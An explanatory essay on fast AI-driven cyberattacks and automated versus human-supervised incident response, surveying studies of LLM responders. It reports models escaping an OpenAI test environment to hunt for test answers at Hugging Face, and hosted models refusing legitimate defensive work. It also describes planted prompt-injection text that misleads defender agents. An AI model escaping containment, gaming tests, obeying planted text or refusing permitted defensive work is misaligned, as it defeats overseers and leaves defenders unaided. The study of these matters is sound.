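The Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure (DIVD) is a mostly volunteer-run non-profit that looks for security holes and warns the people they affect. According to Help Net Security's *AI agent used Zammad zero-days to breach Dutch vulnerability disclosure non-profit* (2026), an AI agent broke into DIVD on 21 September 2026 through Zammad, a helpdesk program.

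The agent used two zero-days, which are flaws that a program's maker has not yet had a chance to fix. The first let it run code on the server without logging in. The second took it from an ordinary account to root, which gives complete control of the machine. DIVD said this took seconds. From there the attackers reached other services and copied data.

DIVD called the attack "loud and very very messy". The agent chose each step itself, sometimes badly. For example, it tried to intercept network traffic while its own password guessing was polluting that traffic. It also left many explanatory comments in its code, which made it easier for DIVD to work out what the code did.

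One timeline of the breach puts detection at 19 minutes, the first response at 19 hours and containment at about 28 hours. The known dates are consistent with this timeline but can't confirm the hours. Help Net Security places the attack on 21 September, and DIVD CSIRT, the institute's response team, lists the case as starting on 22 September.

If the timeline is right, the agent's speed explains only the beginning of the breach. It gained root in a few seconds, too fast for any analyst to stop it, but nearly 19 hours then passed between detection and the first response. If somebody had phoned a volunteer after 20 minutes, and the volunteer had taken a full hour to agree to disconnect the server, the breach would still have been contained more than 26 hours sooner.

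The late response still helped. Help Net Security credits both network segmentation and the team's work after detection with limiting the breach. Segmentation means dividing a network so that an intruder on one machine can't reach all the others. DIVD said it had kept the attackers from going deeper, although they had already done some damage.

### Four kinds of delay

To contain a break-in, a person or software has to notice the attack, alert a person, decide what to do and do it. Any of these four steps can cause delay, though people who say that humans are too slow usually mean the decision.

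At DIVD, most of the delay came between detection and response. The times don't show whether people missed the warning or saw it and misjudged it. At Kennedy's unnamed company, nobody noticed the attack for about four and a half hours, until the encrypted system failed and restarted. Florian Roth, head of research at the security company Nextron Systems, is more concerned about slow decisions. In Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026), he points out that an alert can arrive in seconds while the decision to take a production system offline can still take an hour.

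The medical wholesaler's file server can show how much difference each delay makes. These times, in minutes, are invented:

| | Notice | Alert a person | Decide | Act | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handler asleep, unsure of her authority | 2 | 30 | 60 | 5 | 97 |
| Handler on duty, with authority and a command ready | 2 | 1 | 10 | 0 | 13 |
| Software acts on the alert | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Software acts, but nothing raises an alert for 4.5 hours | 270 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 270 |

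The wholesaler can cut the 97 minutes to 13 without removing the handler, by having someone awake and deciding beforehand what the handler may do. Thirteen minutes is shorter than CrowdStrike's average breakout time and just under the 14 minutes of Kennedy's attack. Automation cuts the time further, to two minutes, which matters against the quickest attackers. But two minutes is still too slow for a 27-second breakout, and software that acts instantly on an alert would have been more than four hours late at Kennedy's company, because there was no alert.

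Automating detection would help there, and it doesn't require giving the software authority to act. Agents may be easy to detect for now. Sophos' *When the attacker is an AI agent* claims that the same signals catch human and AI intruders and that only the speed changes, though Sophos sells detection software. According to Help Net Security, Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre expects the current tools to run into decoys because they favour speed over stealth. It also mentions tarpits, services that deliberately respond very slowly, which delays the attacker and gives defenders time. Attackers could build quieter agents, so defenders shouldn't count on detection staying easy.

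Making analysts click through approvals faster wouldn't help either. SANS describes a person approving a queue of 50 decisions a minute as decoration.

### What a late decision is worth

The third premise, that a late decision is worthless, treats an attack as one event with one finishing time. Many attacks do their damage gradually. The program on the wholesaler's server was rewriting 3,000 files a minute. If the server holds 500,000 files, the program needs about 167 minutes to get through them all:

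| Server disconnected after | Files encrypted | Files saved |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 6,000 | 494,000 |
| 13 minutes | 39,000 | 461,000 |
| 97 minutes | 291,000 | 209,000 |

The handler who takes 97 minutes still saves two fifths of the files, although another 3,000 are lost each minute she takes.

Theft is different because disconnecting the server won't recover customer records that an attacker has already copied. If the copying takes four minutes, a decision after thirteen is too late for those records, though it may still protect others, and changing the stolen passwords may prevent the next theft. So the third premise holds for losses that happen quickly and can't be reversed. For those, the choice is between acting automatically and preventing the theft beforehand.

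### Whether prevention makes speed irrelevant

Marcus Hutchins, the security researcher who stopped the WannaCry ransomware worm in 2017, regards talk of machine speed as marketing in *Machine Speed is a lie*, written as MalwareTech (2026). He denies both that AI has made attacks newly fast and that only AI can stop them. Worms, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine, were faster decades ago. The Morris worm infected a tenth of the internet in under 24 hours in 1988. In 2003, SQL Slammer infections doubled every 8.5 seconds and reached almost every vulnerable system within ten minutes.

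At that rate, one infected machine becomes more than 65,000 in 136 seconds, after 16 doublings. A language model is much slower because it has to generate text before each step. Hutchins also argues that most attackers have little use for one, since they can buy criminal services that already work well. He thinks news coverage gives a false impression of how common AI attacks are. His example is PromptLock, which the press called the first AI-powered ransomware but which was a university research project that nobody had used in a real attack. He recommends preventing attacks over reacting to them with AI.

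Hutchins is right that fast attacks aren't new and that a fast defence doesn't have to use AI. But Slammer weakens the case for having people approve every action, because it shows that people were already too slow for some attacks in 2003, when no one could have approved anything useful in 136 seconds.

Slammer was also easier to prevent than an attack by an agent. It exploited one flaw in one Microsoft product, which Microsoft had patched six months earlier. An organisation that had installed the patch was safe from the worm, however fast it spread. The agent at DIVD chose each step after seeing the result of the last one, so closing one route might only have led it to try another. Roth thinks agents change who is at risk, because skilled human attackers were scarce and concentrated on valuable targets, while agents are cheap enough to search an obscure organisation's old websites and forgotten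 programs for a way in.

Hutchins's claim about adoption, from early September, also soon became outdated. Help Net Security reports that by November the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had responded to numerous incidents involving agentic attack tools at government bodies and critical infrastructure organisations. Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026) reports that Google and its subsidiary Mandiant found attackers letting agents carry out whole stages of live intrusions. In one operation, no human was needed to turn a newly released patch into a working attack. Neither report gives the proportion of attackers who use AI, and most may still do without it, but organisations can no longer treat such attacks as hypothetical.

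Prevention may be better than reaction, but it can't stop every attack. DIVD couldn't have installed a fix for a flaw that nobody had reported, and Kennedy's attackers had valid passwords. According to research quoted in Security Magazine, preventing every intrusion through patching alone is becoming less realistic. However, the flaw that let the agent into DIVD could not be exploited in version 7 of Zammad, so an up-to-date copy would have blocked that route even though nobody knew about the flaw. Segmentation then limited the damage. Roth would go further and withdraw some services entirely, which makes an organisation safer but leaves it without those services.

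Preventive rules, which people write in advance, respond to attacks at machine speed. For example, a rule that blocks the release of patient records to an unfamiliar program takes effect before anybody has noticed an attack. Eurasia Review's essay recommends enforcing such access rules where the data is stored, instead of relying on faster human response. Prevention reduces the number of attacks that need a quick decision, but an organisation still needs a way to handle the ones that get through.

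### Which decisions speed affects

People may not have time to approve containment during the first few minutes of those attacks, but they can still decide in advance what the organisation is willing to lose. The wholesaler's directors can decide on Thursday that software may disconnect the file server if a program starts encrypting it. On Sunday, the software then acts within seconds under a mandate, a written authorisation for named actions under named conditions. Speed also doesn't justify acting on every alert, as the hospital's 5% alert showed.

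Someone who favors machine decisions could reply that rules written on Thursday won't fit an agent that improvises on Sunday. If the attacker moves from the file server to the backup system by a route nobody foresaw, a rule about the file server is useless. This is a good reason to let software choose among several containment measures, and perhaps combine them in ways nobody listed. The directors can still set limits, such as a maximum number of disconnected machines or a ban on deleting backups. The speed of a 14-minute attack may affect which machine the software should isolate, but it doesn't justify letting the software change how the company weighs lost deliveries against stolen records.

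Many other decisions in an incident don't have to be made at the attacker's speed. DIVD reported the breach to the Dutch data protection authority and the national cyber security centre, discussed its options with the police, and announced the breach on 24 September, three days after the attack. European data protection law generally gives an organisation 72 hours after it learns of a breach to notify the regulator, even when, as in this case, an agent gained root in seconds. There is usually also time to meet before responding to a ransom demand or deciding when to restore from backups.

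Some disclosures are more urgent. DIVD had found two flaws in Zammad, a program that other organisations were also using, and neither had a fix. Warning users quickly would help them protect themselves, but publishing too much could show other attackers how to break in. DIVD told Zammad's maker, began notifying the owners of vulnerable systems, and advised users to upgrade to version 7 or take the program offline. Software could have found those systems and drafted the warnings in minutes. DIVD's staff still had hours to decide how much to reveal, and they couldn't have reversed a mistaken announcement as they could reconnect a server.

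## What automated responders have been shown to do

The fastest attacks leave no time to consult a person, but software may still respond to them badly. Since 2025, researchers have run many experiments to test how well it responds, mostly with two kinds of system. One learns by trial and error in a simulated network, and the other uses a language model to read the logs and plan a response.

### Learning a policy in a simulator

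The defenders in the CAGE challenges use reinforcement learning to learn a *policy*, which maps each observation to an action. At first the policy acts almost at random. After each batch of simulated play, the program adjusts it to make actions that did better than expected more likely. The most widely used method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), limits how much a single adjustment can change the policy, so one lucky run can't undo earlier learning. A trained policy picks an action almost instantly.

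The program has to train in a simulator, because a hospital would not let it learn by disconnecting real servers. *Incident Response Planning Using a Lightweight Large Language Model with Reduced Hallucination* (Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu, 2025) notes that accurate simulators are rarely available and that the resulting policies cover few situations. The simulator for the second CAGE challenge, for example, offers only around 20 attacker actions and countermeasures. Simulators also turn logs into numbers, so a line recording that an administrator started a backup may simply add one to a count of suspicious events. *In-Context Autonomous Network Incident Response* (Gao, Hammar and Li, 2026) argues that this discards useful meaning. Even a perfect simulator would not solve the problem of badly specified rewards.

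### How a language-model agent chooses an action

A language model can read the log line itself, and it doesn't need a simulator. The agent built by Hammar and colleagues works in five steps:

1. It reads the alerts and a short description of the system, and looks up any known flaws or suspicious addresses in outside databases.
2. It estimates how far the recovery has got, using six yes-or-no answers. These cover whether the attack is contained, its scope is known, the evidence is safe, the attacker is out, the hole is closed and the service is running again.
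3. It proposes three possible next actions.
4. For each action, it predicts the rest of the recovery three times, continuing until all six answers are yes.
5. It picks the action with the shortest average prediction, updates the six answers and repeats the process.

At the medical wholesaler, the agent might propose disconnecting the file server, resetting one password or scanning every laptop. If its predictions average seven, nine and eleven steps respectively, it disconnects the server because that option has the lowest average. It does not account for the effect on Monday's deliveries.

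The lookups matter because a model's training data doesn't cover flaws discovered after its training. Hammar and colleagues give the example of a model trained on data up to 2020 that receives an alert about a flaw from 2021. A lookup lets the model recommend fixes for that flaw, where otherwise it could only suggest isolating the machine. Lookups don't help the first victim of a new flaw, because nobody has published anything about it yet.

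Steps 3 to 5 are meant to filter out *hallucinated* actions, which Hammar and colleagues define as actions that don't shorten the expected recovery. If each proposal has a 20% chance of being useless and the proposals are independent, the chance that all three are useless is only 0.8%. But the agent must also recognise the useful ones. Hammar and colleagues prove that it will if

*δ* > 2*ηJ*(*J̃* + 1)

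where *δ* is the smallest saving from any useful action, *J* and *J̃* are the longest true and predicted average recovery times, and *η* measures how far the model's predicted probabilities are from the true ones.

This condition is very demanding. If both recovery times are 13 steps and every useful action saves at least one step, *η* must be below 1/364. The model's probabilities for an action's outcomes must then be off by less than 0.3 percentage points in total. In tests, considering more proposals reduced hallucinations much more slowly than the theory predicts, so Hammar and colleagues infer that its conditions weren't fully met. The proof gives a reason to consider several actions, but it doesn't guarantee that the chosen one is safe.

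### A small model with special training

Hammar and colleagues used a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, about a fiftieth the size of the full model. They fine-tuned it (trained it further) on 68,000 examples of incidents and correct answers. Only 500 of these came from attacks on their own test network. Two larger models, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, generated the rest by imitating those 500.

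The agent was tested on logs from 25 published incidents and five false alarms. Each action counted as one unit of time, or two if it included unnecessary steps.

| | Average recovery time | Failed recoveries |
|---|---|---|
| Full agent | 13.46 | 3.00% |
| Agent without lookups | 14.68 | 4.13% |
| Agent without planning | 20.87 | 7.75% |
| Agent without fine-tuning | 25.68 | 12.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 16.21 | 3.30% |
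| DeepSeek-R1, full size | 17.09 | 4.48% |
| OpenAI o3 | 17.28 | 4.21% |

The agent's recovery time was 22% shorter than o3's and 17% shorter than that of the best competitor, Gemini 2.5. Its failure rate was about the same as Gemini's. It also did about as well as PPO in two simulated attacks, although PPO trained for 10 to 20 minutes on each attack and the agent didn't train on either.

Fine-tuning made the biggest difference. The training examples follow the same six stages as the test, so some of the advantage may come from the model learning what kind of answer scores well.

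Hammar and colleagues recommend that people check most of the agent's actions before they are carried out. Elsewhere in the paper, they reject having an operator check every proposal for hallucinations, because that would defeat the purpose of assisting operators. The two positions are compatible if checking a finished plan takes much less work than writing it.

### Comparing predictions with what happens

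The agent in the February 2026 study by Gao and colleagues also predicts which alerts should follow each action. If the actual alerts differ, it revises its theory of the attack. Suppose its theory is that an intruder at the wholesaler has one stolen password, and it predicts that resetting the password will stop the alerts. If they continue, the intruder probably has another way in.

Gao and colleagues report that their agent recovered up to 23% faster than three larger models. However, they relied on another model, GPT-5.2, to judge which actions were useful. GPT-5.2 also helped the agent revise its theories during the test, so anything GPT-5.2 tends to miss could affect both the agent's choices and its score. The test measures time crudely, counting each action as one unit even though the paper says isolating a machine may take seconds and a scan about half an hour.

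The agent also took an average of 20 minutes to produce a five-action plan on one data-centre processor. The entire attack that David Kennedy described to CNN took 14 minutes.

Gao and colleagues used an F1 score to measure how well the model predicted alerts. The score is 1 if the model predicts every alert correctly and adds no false ones. It scored 0.86 for the most common kind of attack in the data but only 0.57 for normal activity, which they attribute to false alarms having no pattern. The lower score matters more for everyday use because normal activity, which made up 16% of the test data, is nearly all the activity on a real network.

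### Rehearsing in a copy of the network

In August 2026, two of the same researchers and a new colleague published a third system in *Hierarchical Agentic Incident Response with Digital-Twin-Validated Attack Inference* (Gao, Chen and Li, 2026). It uses a *digital twin*, a working copy of the network where software can safely try things out. The twin had about 33 components, including servers, routers and sensors.

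One agent infers the attack from the alerts and replays it in the digital twin. If the replay doesn't produce the effects seen in the real incident, the agent may revise its account once. A planner then decides which machine to recover first, a second agent proposes actions for that machine, and a third agent turns them into commands. The system rejects commands that fail in the twin.

The researchers tested three attacks, which they named after the attacker's level of skill:

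| Attack | Attack steps correctly inferred | Successful recoveries | Best general-purpose model | Planning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 50% | 90% | 72% (GPT-5.5) | 80 minutes |
| Experienced | 76% | 88% | 67% (Claude Opus 4.8) | 103 minutes |
| Expert | 100% | 86% | 60% (Claude Opus 4.8) | 107 minutes |

This is stronger evidence than the earlier scores because the commands had to work on running software and the general-purpose models were recent. But the system carried out its final commands in the same twin where it had rehearsed them, and a real network may contain a machine that nobody remembered to copy into the twin. In the novice attack, recovery succeeded even though the agent identified only half of the attack's steps, so a successful recovery doesn't mean the agent understood the attack.

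Planning took more than an hour. That is far too slow to stop a fast attack but may be acceptable for recovery, which often takes weeks. The wholesaler could use a simple rule to disconnect the file server within seconds and let the agent spend the next hour planning how to restore it.

### What counts as a full recovery

All three studies treat an incident as over when the six stages are complete. The wholesaler could reach that point without telling its customers, the police or the regulator that someone had stolen its records. The studies also don't test whether an agent can decide when to pay a ransom or how much remaining risk to accept.

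They also mostly ignore disruption to the business. Hammar and colleagues give a model answer for a server infected with ransomware: disconnect it, look for other infected machines, copy its disk as evidence, wipe it, upgrade every server from Windows XP, and restore the data from a backup. Upgrading every server counts as one action, the same as disconnecting the infected one. At a hospital, the upgrade could take months and break medical equipment that depends on the old software.

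The planner in the digital-twin study multiplies the time an action takes by the number of machines awaiting recovery. If four machines are down, a ten-minute action counts as 40 machine-minutes, regardless of what those machines are used for.

The agents also receive a ready-made description of the network. Responders at an unfamiliar company often have to find out which servers exist, who owns them and what will stop working if they disconnect one. A company that lacks this information won't have an accurate digital twin either.

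### Finding out what happened

Language models now do well on tests limited to investigation. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) tested models on a public Splunk exercise about a defaced website and a ransomware attack at a fictional company. The models searched the company's logs to answer 31 questions, such as where an attack came from, and lost points for using hints. Claude Opus 4.8 earned 93.9% of the points and GPT-5.6 Sol 91.4%.

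The exercise is years older than these models, so they may have seen the answers in training. When Kassianik and colleagues removed the tools to check this, some models could still answer a substantial share of the questions. They also gave the models findings from earlier in the case for 23 of the 31 questions, so the models usually didn't have to start from nothing. *ExCyTIn-Bench* (2025) asks questions about 57 tables of security logs, and the best model in its original tests earned a reward of only 0.606. That result is a year older and comes from a different test, so the gap between the scores doesn't measure how much models have improved.

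A larger budget didn't reliably improve results. When Kassianik and colleagues doubled the budget of a cheaper model, DeepSeek v4 Flash, its score rose only from 73.0% to 73.9%. Even on the smaller budget, it made over 4,400 tool calls, while Opus 4.8 made 603. The higher-scoring models were more selective about what they looked up.

A good investigator also has to recognise when nothing has happened. *SIR-Bench* (2026), a set of 794 test cases, assumes there was no security activity unless the agent finds evidence of it beyond the alert itself, so an agent can't score well by just rewording the alert.

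### Acting on the wrong machine

An agent that identifies the attacker correctly can still disconnect the wrong computer. *OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) tested this by giving four leading models of the time 40 simulated incidents each. In each incident, an attacker sent a deceptive email, used a stolen login, moved to another machine and tried to steal data. The model had 15 steps to read logs and emails, isolate machines, block websites or reset accounts.

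| | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3 | DeepSeek 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents in which it took any containment action | 100% | 62.5% | 75% | 92.5% |
| Incidents with at least one wrong containment action | 82.5% | 45% | 57.5% | 65% |
| Share of incidents with a wrong action, when it acted at all | 82.5% | 72% | 77% | 70% |
| Average step of first containment action | 4.1 | 10.6 | 8.6 | 9.0 |

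Barnes reports that every model identified the real threat whenever it acted, so their problem was a lack of restraint. He describes Sonnet 4.5 as partly calibrated because it waited longest and took wrong actions in the fewest incidents. But the third row, which divides the second row by the first, suggests that it had so few of these incidents largely because it acted less often. It took no containment action in 37.5% of the attacks, and the scoring didn't penalise it for that.

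Many of the mistakes happened because the models acted without checking. Even the most careful model, DeepSeek 3.2, looked at trustworthy evidence about its target before only 54% of its containment actions. That rate would be unacceptable at a hospital where isolating the wrong server cancels operations.

The models may perform better in real use than they did in this test. The prompt listed every containment tool with examples, which could have encouraged the models to use them. Newer models have also been released since. Barnes didn't test human analysts, so the results don't show whether people would have done better.

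### Misleading text in the evidence

An automated responder has to read text the attacker wrote, including emails, filenames and parts of the logs. Language models take in instructions and evidence as the same kind of text, and sometimes treat one as the other. Xu and colleagues call this *instruction boundary collapse*. An attacker can exploit it by planting text that leads the defender's agent to isolate a healthy server or ignore an infected one.

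Barnes planted such text in every incident. Crude attempts to override the agent's instructions succeeded in at most 7% of incidents, while text written to fit its surroundings succeeded in 15% to 25%. Barnes counted an attempt as successful if the agent took an action naming something, such as a machine, that appeared only in the planted text. This measure would have missed text that merely persuaded an agent to do nothing.

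People also fall for planted evidence, but an organisation that runs the same agent on every alert gives an attacker the same weakness to exploit each time. The organisation can reduce the danger without a better model. For example, it could let software isolate a server only if a sensor that the attacker can't write to also reports a problem. It could also withhold the power to disable accounts from an agent that reads incoming emails.

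### Products that already act alone

These experiments used simulations, test networks and recorded logs, but some commercial products already act during real attacks. Microsoft's Defender, for example, can isolate a device or disable a user's account without first asking the customer's staff.

There is little independent evidence on how often such products cut off the wrong device or account. A useful study would follow them at many organisations for a year, count the correct and mistaken isolations, measure the harm from each interruption, and estimate how far the attacks would have spread without the isolations. Vendors have much of this data, but they have an incentive to publish the parts that favour their products.

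The McAfee and CrowdStrike failures show how much harm automatic security software can do when it fails badly, but not how often it makes mistakes in ordinary use. Barnes's results don't show this either, because a commercial product may act only on a few patterns that its maker has tested thoroughly. For now, buyers who want to know how a product behaves on their own network have to test it there, perhaps by first having it record the actions it would take without taking them.

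### Attackers who do something new

Some experts expect inventive attackers to defeat automated defence, however well it does in tests. In a 2022 Forrester post on the autonomous SOC, Mellen claims that "Humans can always outsmart machines." Mellen answers the objection that a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997 by arguing that chess players agree to fixed rules and attackers don't.

The claim is hard to support as a permanent limit on software. The agent that broke into DIVD improvised its attack, so software can presumably improvise a defence too. Defending is still harder in one way, because a defender has to keep the business running and can't be as careless about breaking things as an attacker can.

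Human attackers also outsmart human defenders, often at companies with a well-staffed SOC. To show that humans must stay involved, Forrester would need evidence that humans catch new attacks that machines miss.

In *Why AI Can't Replace Cybersecurity Analysts*, experienced incident responder Lesley Carhart (2025) argues that computers are good at detecting other computers, so attackers respond to better tools by relying more on people. An intruder logs in with a stolen password and uses the administrator's own tools instead of installing malicious software. Even advanced software then has trouble telling whether the person logging in is the administrator or someone who has stolen the account. Carhart concludes that computers will never be great at detecting novel attacks by people.

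But an analyst who sees the same login records has the same trouble. She might phone Sue or remember that Sue is on holiday, though software could also message Sue or read the holiday calendar if the company let it. Someone who knows Sue may notice that she'd never work so clumsily, which is harder to teach a machine. The example therefore shows that a defender needs information from outside the logs, but not that the defender must be human.

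The experiments don't settle the question, because they used familiar attacks. The digital-twin study included guessable passwords and Shellshock, a flaw that became public in 2014, and Barnes's attacker followed a fixed sequence of stages. A fairer test would compare software, analysts and a combination of both on the same network, against skilled hired intruders who could study the defences and choose their own methods.

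### Limits that skill could remove

Better models may well overcome some of these weaknesses by inferring more of an attacker's steps, checking the evidence before acting and planning faster. Hammar and colleagues found that considering more actions added almost no time when they ran the predictions in parallel. Teaching models restraint may be harder. In an early experiment, Barnes trained a small model to respond more carefully, but it still took a wrong containment action in 70% of incidents.

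Planted text is likely to remain a problem for longer, because attackers can improve their text as models improve. Some failures come from a developer's policy rather than a model's lack of skill. In the Splunk exercise, Kassianik and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5 refused in 5 of 93 attempts, even though the task was defensive. A hospital that depends on such a model needs another way to respond if the model refuses during an attack.

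Skill can't make up for information an agent has no way to get. If a thief uses an employee's account exactly as she would, the login records will look the same as if she had logged in herself. A skilled agent could work out that it needs to ask her, but it would still have to wait for her answer or act without it.

An automated responder's skill also doesn't determine whose losses matter more or who is responsible for the result. In Tines' *Is the future of the SOC autonomous?*, Mellen says that analysts must check everything the AI does, partly because they, not the AI, are responsible for the resulting actions. A more accurate model would make fewer errors, but analysts would still be responsible for the ones they missed.

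## AI as an adviser to a human who decides

An organisation can use an AI system's skill without giving it any authority to act. The system gathers the evidence and sets out the options, and a person chooses between them. The case for this arrangement goes like this:

1. In most investigations, the slowest work is assembling information from many separate systems.
2. Machines do that work well, and much faster than people.
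3. Once someone has assembled the facts, the remaining question is which loss to accept.
4. The answer depends on the organisation's goals, which people must set.
5. So the machine should assemble the facts and a person should decide.

Sarker, Janicke and colleagues (2023), in *AI Potentiality and Awareness*, argue for a similar division of labour. They want AI to process more data than any analyst could read, and analysts to make the complex decisions in light of the organisation's goals and risk tolerance. They would also let software run prepared playbooks immediately while notifying the human team. Theirs is a position paper and does not test the arrangement.

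People can set goals in advance and let software apply them, so there must be a further reason to involve a person during the incident. Usually, either nobody foresaw the choice or it is too important to leave to a general rule, and there is time to ask someone.

### Where the time goes

Analysts often run out of time to gather information. Kelly (2026), in *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC*, reports a survey which found that 55% of security alerts are never investigated and only 2% of organisations fully investigate every one. Dropzone AI, which ran the survey, sells software that investigates alerts, so it benefits from a high figure. But *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (2026) describes analysts who can investigate only a limited number of their alerts.

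Part of the difficulty is that the information is spread across different systems. An analyst may find a suspicious login in one, the changed files in another and the employee's holiday dates in a third. *Supervised vs automated response to cyberthreats* (Papanikolaou, 2023) lists this fragmentation among the problems that can lead to incomplete or inaccurate responses.

However, some delays don't come from gathering information. At the Dutch institute, most of the delay seems to have come between detection and the first response, and a better summary would not have shortened it unless somebody was there to read it.

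### One piece of advice, from records to options

Suppose the medical wholesaler's software disconnected the file server at 2:12 on Sunday morning, and the handler now has to work out how to get Monday's deliveries to the hospitals. In this invented example, an adviser starts with 40,000 lines of records from the server, the remote-access system, the backup system and the staff calendar. The remote-access system's clock is an hour slow because nobody changed it in March. The adviser corrects the times, discards what looks irrelevant and produces a timeline, linking each entry to the record behind it:

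- Tuesday 22:00: the nightly backup finishes normally.
- Wednesday 19:40: an administrator's account logs in from an unfamiliar address for four minutes.
- Saturday 22:00: the nightly backup finishes normally.
- Saturday 23:50: the same account logs in from a second unfamiliar address.
- Sunday 2:09: a program starts rewriting files.
- Sunday 2:12: the software disconnects the server.

The attacker may have first got in on Saturday night, after the backup, in which case Saturday's backup is clean. But the Wednesday login could have been either the attacker or the administrator checking something from a hotel. If it was the attacker, every backup since then could contain the attacker's software.

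The adviser then sets out what the handler could do and what each option would cost:

| Option | Orders running again | If the attacker got in on Saturday | If the attacker got in on Wednesday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restore Saturday's backup | Sunday afternoon | Almost nothing lost | Attacker returns; three days of deliveries lost |
| Restore Tuesday's backup | Sunday night | Staff re-enter 900 orders, with some mistakes | Staff re-enter 900 orders, with some mistakes |
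| Check every backup first | Tuesday morning | Monday's deliveries lost | Monday's deliveries lost |

Finally, it puts the chance that the attacker got in on Wednesday at about 30%, but notes that this is a rough guess based on a single login and that Thursday's access log is missing. It adds that the administrator could probably settle the question by saying where she was on Wednesday evening.

If restoring Saturday's backup carries a 30% risk of losing three days of deliveries, it loses 0.9 days on average, slightly less than the one day lost by checking everything. But a hospital that can manage for one day without dressings may not manage for three, so the wholesaler might reasonably prefer to have its staff retype 900 orders. The records don't show how the company would weigh mistakes in those orders against that risk, so the handler and the operations director should decide after phoning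 the administrator.

If the adviser had written only "Restore Saturday's backup (confidence: high)", the handler could have read it faster, but she would have had to base her decision entirely on her trust in the adviser.

### The response at Hugging Face

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, used AI for much of this work in July 2026 while responding to an attack by an AI agent. According to Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions* (2026), OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of two models with their safety guardrails switched off. The models escaped from the test environment and broke into Hugging Face to look for the test's answers.

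AI helped Hugging Face find an intruder. The company reports in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it uses language models to separate real warning signs from daily noise, and that a correlation between several signals exposed the break-in.

The warning seems to have reached people late. Hugging Face published a fuller account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. A summary by the IT company noze, *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, says that several security tools produced signals, but that nothing combined them during the attack or raised the alert to the severity it deserved. Tech Trenches' *The Guardrail Is Now Part of the Attack* differs slightly, saying that the AI system did combine the signals but then failed to alert the on-call team. Both versions are consistent with Hugging Face's own list of repairs, which says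 a high-severity signal now pages a responder within minutes, "any day of the week".

The weekend delayed the response to the attack on Hugging Face. By noze's daily counts, about 11,600 of the 17,600 attacker actions that Hugging Face recovered took place on a Saturday and Sunday, and the last came on Monday, after the security team had cut network access. An AI adviser with no authority to act can cause a similar delay if it rates an attack as routine, in effect deciding that nobody needs to look yet.

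To find out what the intruder had done, the investigators first turned to leading models hosted by other companies. They had to submit real attack commands, and the providers' guardrails blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an incident responder from an attacker. noze identifies the models as Claude Opus and Fable. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model (one that anybody can download and run), on its own machines. This also kept the attacker's data, and the credentials in it, inside the company.

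Agents running on GLM-5.2 went through more than 17,000 recorded events, rebuilt the timeline, listed the credentials the attacker had touched and separated real damage from decoys. Hugging Face estimates that this took hours instead of the usual days. Nobody did the same work by hand for comparison, but the scale makes the estimate plausible. Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* quotes the company's view that reconstructing 17,600 actions by hand was "impractical". At one minute per action, one person would need more than seven working weeks.

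A fast answer could still have been incomplete or wrong. According to noze, a simple scan of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets that investigators found once they had decoded the attacker's traffic. A summary based on the first scan would have missed the rest, and Hugging Face might have kept using secrets that the intruder had. As a precaution, the company also began replacing secrets more widely, which is sensible when the list is incomplete. SANS adds that an attacker of this kind leaves behind partly invented evidence, so an AI that reads it quickly could produce a coherent timeline of events that never happened.

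Responders could make some decisions without fully reconstructing the attack. Hugging Face contained the breach before it heard from OpenAI. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, recounts that when OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke its credentials, it learned that Hugging Face had already done so because the attacker had used them. The responders could close those accounts without knowing who was behind the attack.

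The refusals started an argument about open models. Nvidia took them as proof that defenders need advanced models they can run themselves. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, replied that in some cases open models may help attackers at least as much as defenders. Hugging Face said its experience was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

Regardless of the wider debate about open models, a response team has to plan for the possibility that its AI adviser won't answer. Hugging Face and SANS both recommend that organisations test a model they can run themselves before an incident happens. The wholesaler may not own suitable hardware, in which case it would need to arrange access in advance.

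### Measurements of analysts who use AI

Two controlled trials, both with a vendor's involvement, have tried to measure how much an AI adviser helps analysts in general, which one company's experience can't show.

Microsoft tested its own product, Security Copilot, on 149 novice analysts in 2023. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of the research, reports that the novices worked 25.9% faster with Copilot and were 7% more accurate. The participants knew whether they had it, no journal had reviewed the results, and no independent team has repeated the trial.

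The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, ran the second study, *Beyond the Hype*, for Dropzone AI in 2025. In it, 148 analysts investigated two simulated alerts, some using Dropzone's software and some working without it. Those using the software finished 45% to 61% faster and were 22% to 29% more accurate. The gains are large, but two alerts are a small sample of what analysts see, and Dropzone sponsored this test of its own product.

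Independent research has mostly observed how analysts use AI. The same survey describes a study of 45 analysts at one organisation, who sent 3,090 queries to GPT-4 over ten months. They averaged about seven queries each per month, though a smaller group kept using it regularly. The most common use, at 31%, was to understand a command in the records, followed by writing and editing text at 22%. Analysts used the model mainly to make sense of evidence and seldom to make important decisions. The study didn't measure whether their investigations improved.

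In a separate experiment, reported in *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), Singh and colleagues compared two ways of writing summaries, working with 18 analysts and 50 real incidents. A language model working alone often left out critical details or got facts wrong. When analysts and the model wrote the summaries together, the analysts could save effort and the summaries became more readable and consistent. This supports using AI as an adviser but weakens the second premise, because a model that omits critical details has not assembled the facts well.

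Some omissions happen because the model lacks local knowledge. The data company Databricks found that a single agent with general security knowledge couldn't sort the company's alerts accurately, because it didn't know what normal activity looked like for each alert source or which false alarms each source tended to produce. Databricks replaced it with 17 agents, each specialised in one source.

### Whether the person really decides

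Decades of research on pilots, plant operators and doctors give reasons to doubt the adviser model's assumption that the person at the end of the process makes a decision.

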